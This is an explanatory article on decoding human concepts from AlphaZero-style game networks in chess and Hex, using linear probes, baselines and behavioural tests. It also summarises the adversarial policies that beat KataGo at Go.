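# Human concepts decoded from superhuman game-playing AI, and the attacks that exposed what it misjudges

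## How game-playing networks are trained, probed and attacked

The AI company DeepMind built AlphaZero in 2017 to learn chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) purely by playing against itself. It became superhuman at all three, meaning stronger than the best human players in ordinary games. Although AlphaZero had no human games to learn from, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, decoded many ideas that a chess player would recognise, such as piece mobility, from the numbers its neural network computes.

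KataGo, a Go program of the same family, is also superhuman. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beats KataGo in more than nine games out of ten but is otherwise a poor player. The opponent settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank, on a public Go server, and it lost to a member of the research team who is a Go novice.

The decoded concepts may suggest that such a program understands its game, but its losses to attacks give reason to doubt it. To weigh this evidence, readers need to know a few Go rules, roughly how these programs choose a move, and how researchers probe and attack networks.

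### From the board to a move

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a tree search. The network takes a position and returns two things: a probability for every possible move, and a single number that estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. In the notation of Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*,

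$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s),$$

where *s* is the position, **p** the move probabilities, *v* the expected result, and θ the network's adjustable parameters.

The network receives the position as a stack of grids of numbers, each the size of the board. For chess, twelve grids of ones and zeros mark where the pieces stand, one for each type of piece on each side. The stack repeats these for the last eight positions and adds grids for castling rights, repetitions and move counts, making 119 in all. For Go there are 17 grids, one for each player's stones in each of the last eight positions and one for whose turn it is. The input doesn't include the value of a queen or the safety of a group of stones.

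The body of the network is a chain of residual blocks, twenty of them in the version that McGrath and colleagues studied. Each block applies two convolutions. A 3×3 convolution computes a new number for every point of the board as a weighted sum of the old numbers at that point and its eight neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board. The block then adds its result to what came in:

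$$\mathbf{z}^{l} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{z}^{l-1} + g^{l}(\mathbf{z}^{l-1})\big).$$

Here **z**ˡ stands for the numbers, called activations, that block *l* outputs, *g* for the two convolutions, and ReLU for the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each block therefore adds a correction to its input and passes on the result. In the chess network, every block outputs 256 channels, each an 8×8 sheet of activations, for a total of 16,384 numbers. After the last block, the network splits into two short output stages. The policy head produces the move probabilities, and the value head produces the expected result.

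After one 3×3 convolution, the number at a point depends only on that point and its immediate neighbours, and each further convolution extends this reach by one step. It takes seven convolutions for information to cross a chessboard and eighteen, or nine full blocks, to cross a Go board. Go's rules concern adjacent points and are the same all over the board, whereas a chess queen can cross the board in one move, so Silver and colleagues thought Go well suited to such networks. But whether a large group of stones survives can depend on points at opposite ends of the board.

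### Search, visits and the self-play loop

AlphaZero could simply play the move to which the policy head gives the highest probability. It plays much better if it first looks ahead, which it does by Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step starts at the current position and walks down the tree, at every turn taking the move *c* with the highest score

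$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha\, P(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(c)}.$$

The first term is the average of the value head's estimates for all positions already examined beneath that move, from the point of view of the player to move. In the second term, *P*(*c*) is the policy head's probability for the move, *N*(*c*) is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total for all the alternatives, and α is a constant that sets how much the search explores. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program adds it to the tree and updates the averages along the path. Each such step is a visit. When the visits run out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

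Both terms come from the same network, so the search can only partly correct the network's errors. Suppose α is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. An untried move with a policy probability of 0.2 gets a bonus of 2, which is large on a scale that runs from −1 to +1. An untried move with a probability of 0.001 gets a bonus of 0.01. If the policy head gives a very low probability to the one move that would save the game, and the value head rates the other moves as safe, the search may take a very long time to try the saving move.

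Training turns the search into a teacher. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game and spends 800 visits on each move. For every position it records **π**, the share of visits that each move received, and at the end it records the result *z*. It then adjusts θ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises errors in predicting the game's result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's choices, and the third keeps the parameters small. The network plays better with search than alone, so learning to predict the search's choices makes it stronger. The stronger network then improves the next search, which produces better training targets.

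In chess, the loop began from random play and ran for nine hours and 44 million games on thousands of DeepMind's specialised processors. The trained program lost none of its hundred games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Findings about a chess network are therefore at most indirect evidence about a Go network, even though both are trained the same way.

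Such a program's strength depends heavily on its number of visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimated that the KataGo network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search, passes the best humans at around 128 visits, and is rated more than 600 points above the world's top player at 512 visits. "Superhuman" therefore describes the network and the search together, whereas the probing studies mostly examine the network alone.

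### The rules of Go, with one small position

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19×19 grid. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines (not diagonally) form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group is captured and comes off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move.

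In the position below, on a smaller board, X is Black, O is White, and it is White's turn.

```
    A B C D E F G
 7  . . . . . . .
 6  . O O O O . .
 5  O X X X X O .
 4  O X O . X . .
 3  O X X X X O .
 2  . O O O O . .
 1  . . . . . . .
```

Black's ten stones form a ring, called a cyclic group, around a white stone at C4. The group has two liberties, D4 inside the ring and F4 outside. White plays F4, which leaves Black in atari. Black's best try is D4, which captures the white stone by taking its last liberty. Black now has an eye at C4, an empty space that the group encloses, but it is also the group's only liberty. White plays there and captures all eleven black stones.

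White's last stone, at C4, has black stones on every side, but the move isn't suicide because a player removes the opponent's captured stones before checking the liberties of his own. With a second, separate eye, Black's group would have been permanently safe, because White could not have filled both eyes at once. Players call such a group alive, and they call a group that cannot escape capture dead.

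The rules also forbid any move that recreates an earlier position, which prevents endless repetition. In a situation called a ko, the two sides could otherwise take turns capturing a single stone forever, so a player who wants to retake the stone must first play elsewhere. White's capture at C4 is not a ko because it takes eleven stones and leaves a new position.

A game ends when both players pass in succession. Under the rules in John Tromp and Bill Taylor's *The game of Go*, each side then scores its stones on the board plus the empty points bordered only by its stones. White usually gets a few extra points for moving second. Wang and colleagues used a slightly modified version of these rules, which KataGo had often played under in training. The cyclic groups in their games are far larger than the one above, and the capture takes much longer to prepare, but it works the same way.

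### What KataGo adds

DeepMind deliberately kept AlphaZero simple, and David Wu, who wrote KataGo, saw much room for improvement. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo reached roughly professional strength in a week on about 30 graphics processors. Later KataGo networks were trained for far longer. KataGo uses AlphaZero's self-play loop, with three kinds of additions that are relevant to the attacks.

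One is global pooling, in which KataGo computes the average and maximum of certain channels over the entire board at a few places in the network and feeds these summaries back to every point. As Wu explained in an interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a fight in one corner can depend on a ko in another, and plain convolutions need many layers to carry that information across the board. Pooling needs only one. These summaries are coarse, however, and while they can convey who is ahead or that a ko exists somewhere, they do not show which stones are connected.

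KataGo also learns from more than wins and losses. AlphaZero's value head is trained only on the result of each game. KataGo is trained to predict the result as well as the final score, the opponent's next move, and which player will own each point of the board at the end. Wu reasoned that when a program loses because it wrongly judged a group to be safe, the result alone doesn't identify that group, but the ownership target does show which stones were lost. KataGo's training therefore pushed it more directly than AlphaZero's towards correct judgements about which stones survive.

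KataGo's input also includes some hand-made features that mark stones with one, two or three liberties, stones that the opponent can capture by repeated atari, and groups that are safe even if their owner never moves again. Because the input supplies part of KataGo's knowledge of liberties, a researcher who decodes "this group has two liberties" from its network has discovered little. No feature in Wu's list marks whether a group forms a loop.

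### Probes

To look for a human concept in a network, researchers first have to turn it into a function that gives each position a number or a yes/no label. McGrath and colleagues offer the bishop pair as a simple case: the label is 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. They then run many positions through the trained network, record the activations **z** at some layer, and fit a linear probe,

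$$\hat{c} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b,$$

choosing the weights **w** and the constant *b* so that the output comes as close as possible to the concept's value. The network itself stays as it was. If the probe also predicts well on positions that played no part in the fitting, the concept is decodable from that layer.

A probe's score needs to be compared with a baseline. No layer can contain more information about the position than the board itself, so in principle every concept is already present in the input, though it may be hard to extract. A probe can show that the network has put the concept into a form that a weighted sum can pick up. McGrath and colleagues therefore fitted the same kind of probe to the raw input for comparison. They also fitted probes to random numbers in place of a concept, to check that the method does not find structure where there is none.

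McGrath and colleagues point out that even a probe that passes these checks measures only a correlation. The probe might be detecting something that usually goes along with king safety rather than king safety itself. Or the information might be in the activations without affecting the choice of move. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the network's play changes.

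### Adversaries

Wang and colleagues use "adversary" to mean a player trained only to beat one fixed program, the victim. It can only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its training resembles the self-play loop, except that the opponent is always the victim, which does not learn, and the adversary learns only from its own moves. The researchers let it run the victim's network on any position, as anyone who downloads KataGo can, but not inspect the network's weights.

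Wang and colleagues wanted to train an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to weak humans. A stronger Go player would also beat KataGo, but that would not reveal anything unusual. Because KataGo beats strong humans, the results they sought would form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and only a specific flaw in KataGo can explain this pattern.

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions and perfect play is out of reach, so any real program must make mistakes somewhere. The important questions are how much effort it takes to find a mistake and how serious it is. There was some reason to expect that finding one would take a lot of effort, since each side in self-play profits from the other's mistakes, and an idealised form of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But in practice, a program trains on the positions that come up when it plays itself. If both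 copies misjudge the same kind of position, neither may ever exploit the other's mistake.

### The inference under test

Superhuman play and decodable concepts together suggest an argument that is easy to accept without spelling it out:

1. The agent is superhuman at the game.
2. Human concepts are decodable from its network.
3. The decodable concepts are the ones it plays by.
4. Therefore, the agent understands the game robustly.

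"Robustly" means that the network's judgement holds up even in unusual positions, including those an opponent has chosen to make it fail. McGrath and colleagues claim much less. They argue for premise 2 and state that their probes cannot establish causes, which leaves premise 3 open.

Premise 3 is the obvious one to challenge, but the argument would still be incomplete if it were true. Match results support premise 1 only for ordinary games, and probes support premise 2 only for positions like those in their test sets. A program might use a concept such as "this group is safe" to choose its moves, compute it correctly in nearly every game anyone has played, and still get it wrong when the group forms a closed ring.

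## AlphaZero in chess: human concepts decoded from its network

The evidence that human concepts can be decoded from a superhuman program's network comes mainly from McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind and Google, who worked with Vladimir Kramnik, the world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. AlphaZero made a good test case because human ideas had no obvious way into it. It learned only from the rules and its own games, and no term in its loss rewards play that looks human. Finding human categories in image classifiers and language models is not very surprising, because they learn from labels and text that people wrote.

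### Chess ideas as functions

Chess suits this kind of study because programmers wrote many of its concepts down as code long ago. Before version 12, Stockfish evaluated positions only with a hand-written formula. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) describes the formula's parts. One function adds up the value of each side's pieces (material), another counts the safe squares those pieces can move to (mobility), and others score features such as king safety, control of space in the centre and threats against weak points. The engine adds the results to get a total score. It computes each part once for the middlegame and once for the endgame, then blends the two according to how much material remains.

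McGrath and colleagues took these functions from Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more of their own. Several of theirs are yes/no questions, such as whether the player to move is in check or can capture the opponent's queen, or whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. Defining each concept as a function in advance makes it precise, but a result about "king safety" then applies only to the formula that Stockfish's programmers wrote. A strong player may judge a king's safety quite differently.

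### Fitting and scoring a probe

McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human games. For every position in these games, they computed each concept's value and recorded the network's activations. They then removed duplicates and sampled from the rest. For concepts with a continuous range of values, they used 100,000 positions for training, 30,000 for tuning and 30,000 for the final test. For yes/no concepts, they balanced the sets so that half of the positions had the property. Because some properties are rare in real games, the smallest training set had only 50,363 positions.

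The probe for a continuous concept is a plain weighted sum of the activations, **w**·**z** + *b*. For a yes/no concept, the researchers passed this sum through the logistic function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. In both cases they chose the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i (\hat{c}_i - c_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert_1,$$

where *c*ᵢ is the concept's true value in training position *i*, *ĉ*ᵢ is the probe's prediction, and ‖**w**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights. A probe on one layer of this network has 16,384 weights, one per activation, and at most 100,000 positions to learn from, so without the second term it could easily fit accidental patterns. The penalty makes every weight cost something and drives many of them to exactly zero, hence the name "sparse" probe. The constant λ sets how heavy the penalty is. McGrath and colleagues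 chose it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on positions left out of the fitting.

They scored the continuous probes on the test positions by the coefficient of determination,

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (c_i - \hat{c}_i)^2}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2},$$

where *c̄* is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes/no concepts they took the fraction *a* of correct answers and rescaled it to 2*a* − 1. Guessing by coin toss then scores 0, and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

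McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every concept at every layer of many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. The training run lasted a million steps, each using 4,096 positions. For each concept, they could then plot the probe's score against depth and training time to see where in the network the concept becomes decodable and when in training this first happens.

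The baseline from the raw input matters more for some concepts than for others. The difference in the number of queens is a weighted sum of the input grids, so a probe could compute it perfectly from the raw board, and a perfect score at layer ten would show only that the network had kept the information. Mobility is not such a sum, because how far a rook can move depends on what stands in its way. McGrath and colleagues added a second baseline, the network before training, in case spreading the board over thousands of activations was enough to make the concepts easier to extract. For many concepts, both baseline scores were low. The probes fitted to random values scored zero at every layer and every checkpoint.

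Predictive V-information gives a formal meaning to a rise above these baselines. It measures how much of the information in the board is available to an observer that can perform only limited computations. For an observer limited to weighted sums, it is proportional to the *r*² of the best weighted sum. If the score rises from one layer to the next, the network has done part of the computation of the concept.

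### What became decodable, and when

Stockfish's total score combines everything its programmers thought worth counting. McGrath and colleagues predicted it most accurately from the tenth layer of the fully trained network. By the end of training, probes could predict many concepts with high, though not perfect, accuracy. Accuracy often stayed low in every layer for the first 32,000 or so training steps, about 3% of the run. After that, it rose steeply over the first layers and levelled off, typically by layer ten. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network finishes computing these concepts in fairly early layers, and that the later layers either select moves or compute things that were not on their list.

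Mate threats were an exception, because their score kept rising throughout the network. Whether the opponent threatens checkmate depends on a move they haven't played yet. McGrath and colleagues took the result as a sign that the network does some one-step planning and is still processing threats in its late layers.

For other concepts, the score rose and then fell. Stockfish's threats function became easier to decode during training, then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger still. Material became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 steps. AlphaZero probably wasn't forgetting about threats and material, since it was improving at chess. It may have developed its own assessments that Stockfish's formulas describe less well, or it may have kept the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

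Probes also did badly on many of the concepts about pawns. AlphaZero lost none of a hundred games to Stockfish, so it presumably handles pawns well enough, and the low scores may only mean that its network divides up pawn structures in a way the human list misses. A probe measures the network's agreement with one human-written function, and where they differ, the function may be the one that is wrong.

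DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's network, so outsiders cannot check these results directly. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the method on networks from Leela Chess Zero, an open project in which volunteers train chess networks the way DeepMind trained AlphaZero. They chose a family of networks with nearly the same design as AlphaZero's, including the twenty residual blocks, and probed twelve checkpoints for eight concepts and one set of random labels. The results looked very similar to AlphaZero's. Check was the first concept to become strongly decodable, and threats to either side's queen followed soon after. The findings therefore do not depend on one private network, although a repetition with the same kind of probe has the same limitations.

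### Twelve positions with a queen to take

McGrath and colleagues took their most accurate probe for Stockfish's total score, the one at layer ten, and compared its predictions with Stockfish's scores on the test positions. They then examined the largest 0.05% of the errors, or 15 of the 30,000 positions. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

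The capture was part of an unfinished exchange. Suppose Black's queen has just taken White's, and White can recapture. Stockfish's formula counts the pieces on the board, so it puts Black about nine pawns ahead, although the material will be level once White recaptures. The researchers had fitted the probe to reproduce the formula's score, but its prediction erred toward the material balance after the recapture.

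Stockfish's formula gets such positions wrong, but its search continues while captures are pending, so the misleading count does not decide the move. AlphaZero has no extra code for this. Its search may stop in the middle of an exchange, and the value head's output for that position goes straight into the averages that guide the search. Training should therefore push the network to allow for an imminent recapture. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the probe's errors reflect this, and that the network contains a minimal form of look-ahead. Pálsson and Björnsson found something comparable in the neural network that Stockfish later adopted. They compared it with the old formula and showed that the network can detect certain threats without any search.

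The explanation is plausible, but it rests on 12 positions, which the researchers examined because the errors were large. It would also help to know how often a queen can be taken in positions where the probe and Stockfish agree. The errors may have a less interesting cause. Stockfish often gives a bad score to a player whose queen is under attack, so the fitting procedure may have made the probe treat an attacked queen as a sign of a bad score, and the probe may have overshot in these 12 positions.

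### From concepts to the network's evaluation

A concept can be decodable from the middle of the network and have nothing to do with what comes out at the end. McGrath and colleagues approached this problem from the output side. They set the activations aside and tried to predict the value head's estimate *v* from human concepts alone, using the formula

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c} + b).$$

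Here **c** is a list of concept values for the position, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1, the same range as *v*. They fitted the weights on 100,000 positions by minimising the absolute error. According to Pálsson and Björnsson, they avoided squared error because it made the pieces' values too low.

The first list held only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Beginners learn that a knight or a bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Relative to the pawn's weight, the weights of the other pieces approached these values after about 128,000 training steps. By these values, a player who has a rook against the opponent's knight is ahead by the equivalent of two pawns. If the pawn's weight is 0.2, for example, the formula predicts an expected result of tanh(2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.38, a clear advantage but far from a certain win.

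The second list held six of Stockfish's broader terms, scaled so that their weights could be compared. Before training, none of the weights differed reliably from zero. The weights for material and space did by 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility did only after 8,000 steps, and they grew substantially from about 32,000 steps on, when the probe scores also climbed.

The remaining term, imbalance, is Stockfish's bonus for certain combinations of pieces, such as the bishop pair. It gained a small weight at around 32,000 steps and soon lost it, so AlphaZero's evaluation hardly seems to depend on imbalance. Probes could still decode it from the network's early layers, though not from the last layer before the output heads. Decoding a human concept from a network therefore doesn't show that the program uses that concept when it plays.

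The regression is more closely tied to the program's decisions than the probes are, but it shows only how concepts correlate with the value head's output. If two concepts usually rise and fall together, the fit can divide the weight between them in a way that doesn't reflect the network's computation.

### Opening play and human history

The checkpoints also let McGrath and colleagues compare AlphaZero's progress with that of human players over the centuries. They looked at which opening moves the policy head preferred without any search. Entropy is one measure of how varied these preferences are. It is zero if the same move is always chosen and grows by one bit each time the number of equally likely moves doubles. White has 20 possible first moves, and the untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over them, so its entropy is about log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits. After a million training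 steps, the entropy had fallen to 2.86 bits on average.

Human openings, by contrast, became more varied over time. In recorded games between 1400 and 1800, nearly everyone opened with 1. e4, which moves the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy was only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits among top players. McGrath and colleagues do not know why the trends differ. One possibility is that the archives preserve the games of fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's record includes its beginner games.

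Self-play evidently doesn't lead to a single set of chess preferences, since different training runs of AlphaZero favoured different moves in the same position. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, which many experts now consider equally good. One is a6, a one-square pawn move, and the other is the Berlin Defence, which Kramnik brought into top-level play. Two of four training runs gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave a6 a probability nearly as high.

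AlphaZero's network began to favour sensible openings at about 25,000 training steps and had largely settled on them by 60,000. In that window, the combined probability it gave to the four most popular replies to 1. e4 rose from 20% to 80%. Material and mobility gained weight in the regression on the value head over roughly the same period.

Kramnik's assessment put AlphaZero's learning in the same order as the regression, with material first and king safety later. He studied games between checkpoints before seeing any of the other results. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of material, and it lost all 100 games to the version at 32,000. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he saw the main improvement in king safety, especially in judging attacks and sacrifices. The agreement with the regression is the study's best evidence that the human concepts are related to how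 AlphaZero plays. But nearly everything about a network improves during the steep part of its training, so the concepts and the play could have improved together without being connected.

### What the scores leave open

McGrath and colleagues say that their probes find correlation, not causation. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) shows that a concept can be decoded from a network that makes little use of it. The paper studies Maia-2, a network that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make, including mistakes. The researchers collected positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating setting and the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts were about 96% accurate at every setting, but the share of best moves rose from 14% in the lowest rating band to 89% in the highest. When the researchers retrained only the final layer,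 separately for each concept, the lowest band's share rose to 83%, so the earlier layers already held the information in usable form.

Maia-2 is an extreme case of a network disregarding what it has computed, because its designers trained it to reproduce human errors. AlphaZero was not trained that way, but neither was Leela, and Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found correct solutions to chess puzzles in the middle layers of a Leela network that its final layers overrode. Without intervening on the activations, researchers can at least compare the probes' results with the network's play. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) did this for the board game Hex in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, at about the same time as the AlphaZero study.

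McGrath and colleagues also warn that a probe may be tracking a different concept that correlates with the intended one. This is a serious worry in chess, where the side with more pieces usually has more mobility as well. If material and mobility had a correlation of 0.7 in the test positions, a probe that picked up only material would reach an *r*² of 0.7² = 0.49 for mobility. Comparison with a baseline that uses the raw input guards against this mistake, because material is easy to extract from the board and the baseline would score about 0.49 too. The comparison does not help when the confounding concept is something the network has computed itself.

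There is no score above which a concept counts as represented. An *r*² of 0.75, for example, leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained, and whether that matters depends on the baseline and on which positions account for that quarter. McGrath and colleagues set no threshold and describe many concepts as reconstructible "at least in part".

McGrath and colleagues think their list of concepts mainly covers what happens in the early layers, because most scores level off or decline after that. They also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no human concepts and breaks a layer's activations down into a small number of recurring patterns. They could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

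All the probe scores come from positions in human games. In one respect this tests generality, since AlphaZero had trained only on games against itself. But the human players weren't trying to confuse a neural network, and McGrath and colleagues sampled the positions at random rather than looking for ones that the network would misjudge.

Probes can do worse on less familiar positions. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested this with Chess960, a variant that starts with the back-row pieces shuffled. They studied a transformer, a different type of network from AlphaZero's, that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. They fitted probes for six concepts on standard positions and tested them on 240 Chess960 positions labelled by expert players. With their most accurate method, accuracy fell by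 4 to 11 percentage points across the six concepts. For knight outposts (strong advanced squares for a knight), it fell from 84% to 72%.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But probes they both fitted and tested on Chess960 did no better on average, so these positions may be harder to classify, or 40 per concept may be too few. The experts chose the positions as clear examples of each concept, not to make the network fail.

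Random sampling also makes an average score insensitive to rare mistakes. Suppose a network badly misjudges a kind of position that turns up once in 10,000. A test set of 30,000 positions would contain about three examples. Even if the probe's errors on those three were ten times the usual size, they would add only about 1% to the total squared error, and an *r*² of 0.75 would fall to 0.7475. But an opponent who knew how to create such a position could do so in every game.

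## AlphaZero in Hex: probes compared with tests of play

McGrath and colleagues could link their chess probes to AlphaZero's play only loosely, through a regression and Kramnik's reading of the games. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues at Brown University examined both the network and the moves of a single agent that plays the board game Hex. For each of nine concepts, they fitted probes to the network and wrote a behavioural test, a set of positions that show whether the agent's moves fit the concept.

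### The game and the agent

Hex players take turns placing stones on a rhombus-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player owns two opposite sides of the board and wins by joining them with an unbroken chain of stones. Stones never move or leave the board. A game cannot end in a draw, and Black, who moves first, wins with perfect play. People usually offset this advantage by letting the second player swap sides after the first move, but the agents here played without that rule.

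For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 Hex networks by AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, to measure how playing strength depends on computing power. MoHex, a conventional Hex program, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and Jones's best agents were on a par with it. Lovering and colleagues mainly studied one of Jones's 9×9 agents, whose network has eight layers of 512 neurons. With 64 search visits per move, it wins 92% of its games as Black against MoHex.

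This network has no convolutions. Its first layer receives the board as a flat list of cells, so its design doesn't encode which cells are adjacent.

### A bridge and eight other patterns

The bridge is the simplest of the nine concepts. In the position below, Black (X) is trying to connect top and bottom, and White (O) is trying to connect left and right. Each row sits half a cell to the right of the one above, so a cell touches the cells to its left and right, the two nearest above and the two nearest below.

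```
    A B C D E
 1  . . X . .
 2   . . X . .
 3    O . . O O
 4     . X . . .
 5      . X . . .
```

Black's stones at C2 and B4 don't touch, but they share two empty neighbours, B3 and C3. This pattern is called a bridge. If White plays in either cell, Black can play in the other and complete the chain from top to bottom, so the two stones are effectively connected.

The crescent, trapezoid and span are larger patterns that guarantee a connection in the same way, and edge templates guarantee a connection between a single stone and a side of the board. Two more concepts concern ladders, in which the attacker keeps pushing along a row and the defender must block every push. In a bottleneck, the defender succeeds in blocking the attacker. A ladder escape is a stone already in the ladder's path that lets the attacker break through.

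Lovering and colleagues call the remaining two concepts negative because they identify moves to avoid. A dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whichever player fills it. Captured cells effectively belong to one player already. If White plays in one cell of a pair that Black has captured, Black takes the other, and White's stone is dead.

### Probes on generated boards

The chess study used positions from human games. Lovering and colleagues instead generated about 2,500 positions for each concept, which let them control what else was on the board. To make a board with a bridge, they placed the pattern somewhere on an empty board and scattered random enemy stones around it. To make one without a bridge, they moved the bridge's stones to random cells and kept everything else statistically the same, so a probe can't distinguish the two kinds of board by counting stones.

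Several concepts have two versions. In the short-term version, chains link the pattern to the player's edges, as in the position above, so using it correctly wins the game. In the long-term version, the pattern has no such links and can only help later.

For each concept and layer, they fitted a linear probe to say whether the pattern was present. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board at random, using the same rearrangement each time, and fitted new probes to the network's activations on the scrambled boards. A scrambled board contains the same information as the original, but the stones no longer form patterns that mean anything in Hex. The score they report is

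$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real boards} - \text{accuracy on scrambled boards}.$$

For example, a probe that was right on 95% of the real boards and 70% of the scrambled ones would have a selectivity of 25 percentage points. The subtraction removes the accuracy the probe could reach from the positions of individual stones, without the network's knowledge of Hex.

### Positions with one right answer

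The behavioural tests used 100 positions per concept. For the bridge, the researchers placed the pattern at random and connected both ends to Black's edges. They then gave White chains that reached the bridge from both sides, and added any stones needed to make the position legal. The 5×5 position above is built the same way. White enters the bridge, and the agent passes the test if it plays the other cell. Any other move loses immediately. An agent that chose at random among 40 empty cells would pass 2.5% of the time.

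The behavioural tests need a threat of losing because AlphaZero's training loss depends on who wins, not on how soon, so an agent with a safe win may play almost anything. The supplement to *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* describes a position in which Black could end the game at once. In most of 100 searches, the agent preferred a move that formed another bridge and won a turn later. From another position, where three bridges already guaranteed the win, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Counting these as failures would have mistaken a lack of hurry for ignorance. When the researchers removed White's threat from the tests, the agent did pass them less often.

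There is no correct reply to force for dead and captured cells, so the agent played on against itself from each position. It failed the test if it ever filled one of the useless cells.

### Where the two kinds of evidence agreed

By the end of training, the two methods gave these results:

| Concepts | Probes | Tests of play |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span, edge | high selectivity, slightly lower for the long-term versions | the agent uses them to win |
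| Ladder escape, bottleneck | easy to detect, but low selectivity | the agent uses them to win |
| Dead and captured cells | lower selectivity than for most other concepts | the agent fills a useless cell in about 25% of tests |

For the connecting patterns, the agreement between the probes and the tests of play is good evidence that the agent has the concepts in some usable form. The ladder results show why the control is necessary. Probes detected ladders easily, but they could do nearly as well on scrambled boards. Without the control, ladders would have looked like one of the network's best-encoded concepts. Lovering and colleagues suggest that ladders, which occur along the edges, have few possible configurations for a probe to learn.

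The failures on dead and captured cells are harder to interpret. Lovering and colleagues say that the agent is "either blind or agnostic" to some winning moves. Filling a dead cell wastes a turn, but this doesn't affect the result if the game is already won. The tests for these two concepts lack the threat of losing that made the other tests informative, so a failure may reflect either misjudgement or indifference. The lower probe scores fit both explanations, because training does little to make the network encode a distinction that rarely changes the result. MoHex, which plays 9×9 Hex perfectly, could help distinguish the two explanations by showing how often a wasted move turned a win into a loss.

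### Search finds the moves first

Jones saved checkpoints during training, 20 of them for the main agent, so Lovering and colleagues could compare when behavioural test scores and probe accuracy improved. The agent began to do better on the behavioural tests about halfway through training. At first it passed more often with search than with the policy head alone, but the policy head later caught up. Probe accuracy generally began to rise only after play had first improved, except for the ladder concepts, which probes detected early. Both test scores and probe accuracy had levelled off by the end of training.

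The agent's scores for individual moves gave an even earlier sign. Before it reliably chose the right move, it scored that move more than one standard deviation above the average in a growing share of tests. This is a weak criterion, since several moves in a position can meet it at once. The researchers call the agent's information at this stage "pre-conceptual". For the bridge, this information turned into correct play about 60% of the way through training.

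Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers the concepts and the network then learns them through self-play. "Discovers" may overstate what the search does, because Black's saving move in the 5×5 position also ends the game. A search that happens to try that move can detect the win from the rules alone, without any concept of a bridge. The policy head can't look ahead, so its pass rate without search is better evidence that the network itself has learned the pattern.

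The network's knowledge of the board developed in a similar order. The first layer has a list of weights for each cell, and Lovering and colleagues measured how similar these lists were for different pairs of cells. By the fifteenth checkpoint, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours on the board. This similarity between neighbours began to appear about halfway through training, after the first gains on the behavioural tests, so the network didn't learn the board's layout before the patterns. Early on, the search could make up for what the network lacked, because it applies the rules directly.

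The exact order depends partly on how the researchers defined the start of learning, which was a 5% rise over the starting value. The starting values are not comparable, because random play passes a bridge test a few times in a hundred, while a yes/no probe is right half the time by chance. The lag between search and policy head is easier to trust, because the researchers used the same tests for both.

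### Short-term patterns in the last layers

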